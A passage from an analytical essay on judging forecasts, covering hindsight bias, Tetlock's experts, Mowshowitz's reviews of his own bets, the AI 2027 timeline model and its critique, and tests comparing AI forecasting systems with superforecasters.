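The philosopher Kevin Dorst extended the argument to people's memories of their own opinions. Someone may say 60% without being sure that 60% is exactly what they think. If they trust their own judgment, they should expect their real opinion to be higher when the event happens. So when it happens, they should raise their estimate of how likely they had thought it was. Dorst shows that this follows from the ordinary rules of probability.

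Critics of Dorst's argument replied that the number the forecaster gave doesn't change. One compared the shift to a student seeing the answers after an exam and claiming to have known them all along. Dorst accepts that the shift isn't rational for someone who is certain of their earlier opinion. A written forecast therefore establishes what the forecaster said, and written reasons make it harder to invent better ones later. Neither establishes what the evidence supported, so Hedden's argument still applies to the judge.

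### Near misses and Mowshowitz's own reviews

Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins's review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that experts often excused their own failed predictions as near misses, but almost none of them excused their rivals' failures that way. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.

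Experts who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian later cited the 1991 coup attempt by hardliners as a near miss, saying it had almost succeeded. Tetlock notes that such a defence can be valid. But experts who relied heavily on such excuses tended not to change their confidence after a failure. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that neither liberals nor conservatives expected Mikhail Gorbachev's radical reforms, yet virtually everyone felt they had been right in some way.

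Experts also said that they had made "the right mistake", arguing that it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for this defense, but the adjustment did not close the gap between "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and the more accurate "foxes", who combine many. Collins explains that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that their own earlier probabilities required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%.

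Mowshowitz's rewinding question could easily produce the same excuses, because answering it means imagining how things might have gone differently. But if an event could easily have gone either way, that is a good defence of someone who gave it a 30% chance and a poor defence of someone who gave the opposite result 98%. An expert who was sure of Soviet repression and then says the coup nearly succeeded is admitting that the outcome was uncertain. The question is least likely to produce excuses when judges ask it about successes as well as failures, and about rivals' predictions as well as their own.

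Mowshowitz's review of his 2023 bets on Manifold partly meets this standard. He won 179 units betting that Vladimir Putin would stay in power, but said the bet wasn't especially good, because there had been a real risk that Putin would fall and better odds were available later. He won 24 on a bet about Finland and Sweden joining NATO but called his own logic bad, because he hadn't asked whether Finland would join without Sweden. He lost the most, 430 units, betting that inflation would be high. He still called the market's 27% chance "pretty bonkers" and said the low inflation had been fortunate.

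Of his 12 losing markets, Mowshowitz admitted a mistake in about four, on Trump's indictment, Twitter's revenue, AI coding and augmented reality. He blamed luck for two losses, on inflation and on a nuclear detonation that didn't happen. In two more, he doubted the ruling or the data behind it, and in the other four he reached no clear verdict. He seems to have admitted mistakes more often than Tetlock's experts did, though he was still judging himself.

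His revised probabilities are less reassuring, because most of them moved towards what happened. He lowered his probability of a ceasefire in Ukraine from 24% to 15% and of a new global health emergency from 42% to 30%, and neither happened. The outcome alone would justify the second change only if he had been very unsure of the right figure, for instance if 16% and 68% had seemed equally plausible. He did give a separate reason, that such declarations usually come with some warning. He could have thought of that beforehand, but it is hard to know whether he would have looked for that reason if an emergency had occurred.

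A verdict can also depend on when the judge gives it. In his review of the 2021 predictions, Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with the 15% chance he had given to a major flare-up in the war between Russia and Ukraine that year. He wrote the review in early 2022, during a new crisis that he thought was "standard posturing". He still expected no fighting, though he acknowledged that such situations sometimes go wrong. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022.

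The invasion came after the forecast's deadline, so it doesn't show that 15% was too low for 2021. But when Mowshowitz approved the number, he held a view of Russia's intentions that proved wrong within two months. If he had written the review in March, he would probably have chosen a higher number.

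## Judging forecasts about AI and forecasts made by AI

Mowshowitz did not discuss AI in his 2020 essay, so its application to AI comes from his later writing and other people's research. Long-range AI forecasts mostly belong in hard mode, where a judge has no long record or good market to compare a prediction with. A forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2040 has only one outcome, and nobody will know it for years. Forecasts about different AI milestones also tend to succeed or fail together, since most of them depend on how fast the same technology improves. Market prices help less than usual because few traders want to tie up money for a decade or more.

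### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Alexander helped write it. The group also published a statistical model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. A physicist who blogs as titotal wrote a long critique of the model, and Mowshowitz replied in June 2025 with *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Hindsight bias couldn't affect titotal or Mowshowitz, because nobody knew the outcome yet.

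The model's simpler method starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model starts this "time horizon" at 15 minutes and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters put about 40% probability on every later doubling also taking 4.5 months, and about 40% on a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

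On the second curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. These times add up to at most 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings there are. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years.

The main reason given for the shortening is that the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Mowshowitz agrees, and says that someone who can sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten. titotal doubts this for both people and AI, partly because short tasks have many tutorials and long ones have few.

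titotal also objected that the model used single values for the starting horizon and for the 10%, with no range of uncertainty around them. The table shows how much the 10% matters. One forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, thought a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of 1.5 months, and the other, Eli Lifland, thought it needed 10 years. The figures assume 2,000 working hours in a year and leave out a further speed-up that the model adds for AI helping with AI research.

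| Shortening per doubling | Months until a 1.5-month horizon | Months until a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 |

Critics also tested the model with an absurd starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025. Much of this is due to the superexponential curve. Starting 60 billion times lower adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant rate, but on this curve they delay reaching a 1.5-month horizon by only 15 months.

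Mowshowitz accepted that this exposed a fault and called such tests a great way to fix a model. He said the shortening was supposed to begin around now, as AI starts to speed up research, and should not apply to an AI that can't yet manage tasks of a few minutes. The model always started at 15 minutes, so he didn't think the fault affected the forecast.

He is right that the starting point matters little. Cutting it to 7.5 minutes would delay the 1.5-month horizon by less than two months. But this also means measurements of current AI capabilities have little influence on the date. The date depends largely on the initial doubling time and the 10%, and the authors chose the 10% by judgment.

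Mowshowitz accepted several other criticisms:

- The authors had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this supported a faster trend. He agreed with titotal that it points to slightly slower progress.
- Run backwards, the model implied that progress in AI algorithms was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%.
- The write-up of the second, more complex method showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The code ignored the curve and used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. Mowshowitz thought this was a legitimate technique, but agreed that the authors should have said so.

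Another problem bothered Mowshowitz more than it had titotal. Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed by a factor of 80 about the time horizon needed in the first method, yet both gave half a month for a similar threshold in the second. Mowshowitz asked how both sets of estimates could make sense. He had used the same kind of check on Alexander's forecasts for 2019.

The two men disagreed most about what to do with a model that has these faults. titotal wanted a model to have strong conceptual support or a good fit with existing data before anyone acted on it. He thought this one had neither, and he had seen people base life decisions on it. He declined to give his own dates because he thought precise forecasts would make people overconfident and leave them unprepared when something stranger happened.

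Mowshowitz replied that people have to make decisions anyway. In his view, the alternative to a rough model is usually a made-up number or no number at all, and most other AI forecasts would fail sooner under the same scrutiny. Lifland called the model the "least bad" available and said that publishing it let people like titotal criticise it. Mowshowitz thought that even the least bad model has to be good enough to be useful, and that this one was. He considered 2027 "totally plausible" for a superhuman coder, though his own median was substantially later.

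Mowshowitz has the better argument for publishing the forecast and its reasoning. titotal found the unused curve because he could read the code, and nobody can check a hunch that way. But titotal has a good argument against giving the model's dates much more weight than the authors' opinions. The simulations depend heavily on numbers the same people supplied, so they are less independent as evidence than they look.

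Mowshowitz said that more uncertainty would make both earlier and later dates more likely. But one of his readers pointed out that the effect can't be symmetrical, because a forecast made in 2025 for 2027 can be at most two years too late but could be decades too early.

By the time Mowshowitz replied, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland's revised estimates were generally a year or two later. Mowshowitz attributed Lifland's change partly to fixes in the model and partly to somewhat disappointing AI releases. One such revision is weak evidence about whether the original forecast was reasonable, but several in the same direction would suggest that the authors' original dates were too early.

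### Does a good record carry over to AI?

If the reasoning behind an AI forecast is hard to judge, one alternative is to trust people who have forecast other things well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022 by asking 169 superforecasters and experts to make forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

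Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
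| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four questions were independent, the experts would have given the combined result about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But a single mistake about the pace of AI could explain all four misses. The evidence in the experts' favour would then be closer to that from one question, where the ratio is between 2 and 4.

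The experts may also have done better because they expected more technological change in general. That expectation made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

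Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving numbers. Forecasters should therefore have to explain why they depart from the trend, although extending a trend can't predict when it will break.

The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. A good record is therefore a poor way to choose between rival estimates of long-term AI risk, at least when it covers 38 questions. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

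### Testing the judgment of reasons

Mowshowitz's alternative to a long record is to examine a forecaster's reasons. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this on 55,463 rationales, the written explanations that accompany forecasts, from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns, such as using statistics from past cases, relying on gut feeling or oversimplifying. The researchers then chose weights to predict accuracy, used them to combine the scores into one number, and checked the weights on forecasts they had held back.

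This number had a correlation of .19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, measured by how much the forecast's Brier score beat those of other recent forecasts on the same question. When the researchers averaged over each person's forecasts for a season, the correlation with the person's accuracy rose to .51. Much of the increase comes from averaging, which removes some of the luck in single results.

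The scores were most useful for identifying bad forecasts. In the lowest-scoring third of forecasts, the average result improved by 0.09 Brier points from the worst group to the best. The improvement was only 0.01 in the middle third and 0.02 in the top third.

A forecaster's past accuracy still predicted their accuracy over the next season better than the scores did, with a correlation of .70 compared with .55. For a single forecast, the scores did slightly better, at .16 compared with .13. This supports Mowshowitz's view that a judge can learn something from the reasoning behind one prediction, but a correlation of .16 leaves almost all of the variation in results unexplained.

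Human readers did worse than the model. On 5,190 of the rationales, other forecasters' ratings correlated .07 with forecast accuracy, compared with .23 for the model's scores. The readers rated longer rationales higher, even though length had almost no relationship with accuracy. They also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign of a bad forecast.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the readers, because GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability and they did not, which made overconfidence hard for them to judge. In a second study, with different questions and instructions, human ratings did slightly better than the model's scores for single forecasts (.19 compared with .16), but they were still worse at identifying good forecasters (.33 compared with .46) and still favoured length. The questions in that study resolved in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended,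 so the model couldn't have succeeded by remembering the answers.

Karvetski and colleagues warn that people may leave out their real reasons or invent better ones afterwards. Their results also don't show that using the better reasoning patterns makes a forecast more accurate. The results do support one part of Mowshowitz's method, looking for obvious mistakes, but they give less support for choosing the best of several competent forecasts by reading the arguments. They are also a reason to be careful with a forecast like *AI 2027*, which came with five research appendices, because readers tend to mistake length for quality.

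The study did not test whether it works better to compare a forecaster's probabilities with each other and ask about them, as Mowshowitz does.

### How tests of AI forecasters go wrong

AI forecasters can answer hundreds of questions quickly, which should put them in easy mode, but testing them fairly is difficult. Waiting for real outcomes takes months, so researchers often ask about events that have already happened and try to keep the answers from the system. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers leak.

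The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a system on an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can only have an answer by 2025 if she died before then. A system can therefore infer from the test date that the answer is no. At least 10% of the questions in one published set were trivial for this kind of reason.

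Search engines are another problem because their rankings may reflect later events even when the pages are old. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. AI systems can also find and copy human forecasts of the same question, so an AI may match human forecasters only because it has read their answers.

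Even without leaks, the usual measures can mislead. Calibration, for example, can favour the less informative forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each a 1% chance is certain to look perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the others, and a front-runner wins. The 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and the 0.5% forecasts never do, so this forecaster looks worse calibrated.

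The Brier and log scores both favour the better-informed forecaster. The average Brier score is 0.0085 for the front-runner forecasts and 0.0099 for the equal ones, and the total log scores are about −3.2 and −5.6. The calibration is poor partly because there was only one election. If front-runners won about half the time, the 10% forecasts would look well calibrated after enough elections.

Brier scores also depend heavily on how common the events are. If events of a certain kind happen with frequency *b*, someone who always forecasts *b* has an expected score of

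*b*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)*b*² = *b*(1 − *b*).

Always forecasting the base rate gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 for events that happen half of the time, but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Lower scores are better, so a system with no special knowledge that scores 0.0475 on rare events can look better than a skilled one, which might score 0.15 on close elections.

Mixing the two kinds of question doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of the questions are about rare events and half are coin flips. A system that predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill at the coin flips scores 0.125. One that has no skill at the rare events but improves its score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.099, which looks better. So even when everyone answers identical questions, the mix of questions determines which skills count most.

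### Results against human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuously updated test of AI forecasting. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

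Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this in *Not So Fast*, saying the test compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound, and the institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

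Another weakness of the market questions is that the test gives forecasters the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. A system that copied the price would have done better than most of the others, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgment. Mowshowitz's Green Knight test avoids this problem because a system that always agrees with the market never bets.

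Live contests avoid both the leaked answers and the old human baseline. Metaculus runs one in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026) that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

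The professionals had won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The best bots have clearly closed much of the gap, though one close season isn't enough to show that the teams are equal. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026, and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. The result also depends heavily on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 lost by about 12 points per question.

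Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. Another live test, *WorldCup Arena* (2026), had six AI models forecast the whole 2026 football World Cup. They did 20 to 44 points better on questions about the tournament as a whole than on single matches, so even within one sport, a system's apparent skill depends on the questions it is asked.

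Most of these results concern events that resolve within weeks or months. Alexander tried some longer-term questions for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026. He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the rate of colds in the US was to halve by 2040, and they gave 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. One system took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could share the same mistake, and readers tend to overrate long lists of sources.

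Alexander then asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. The systems gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He thought such a strange event was probably outside the kinds of questions they are good at, and noted that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI before. He also admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views, especially since his movement was putting money and effort into the treaty.

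His doubt is reasonable, because a good record on short-term questions doesn't show that these systems can predict unprecedented treaties. But the doubt applies equally to a forecast of 30%, and he might not have raised it against a number he liked. To argue that 1% is too low, he would have to point to something specific that the systems missed or misjudged.
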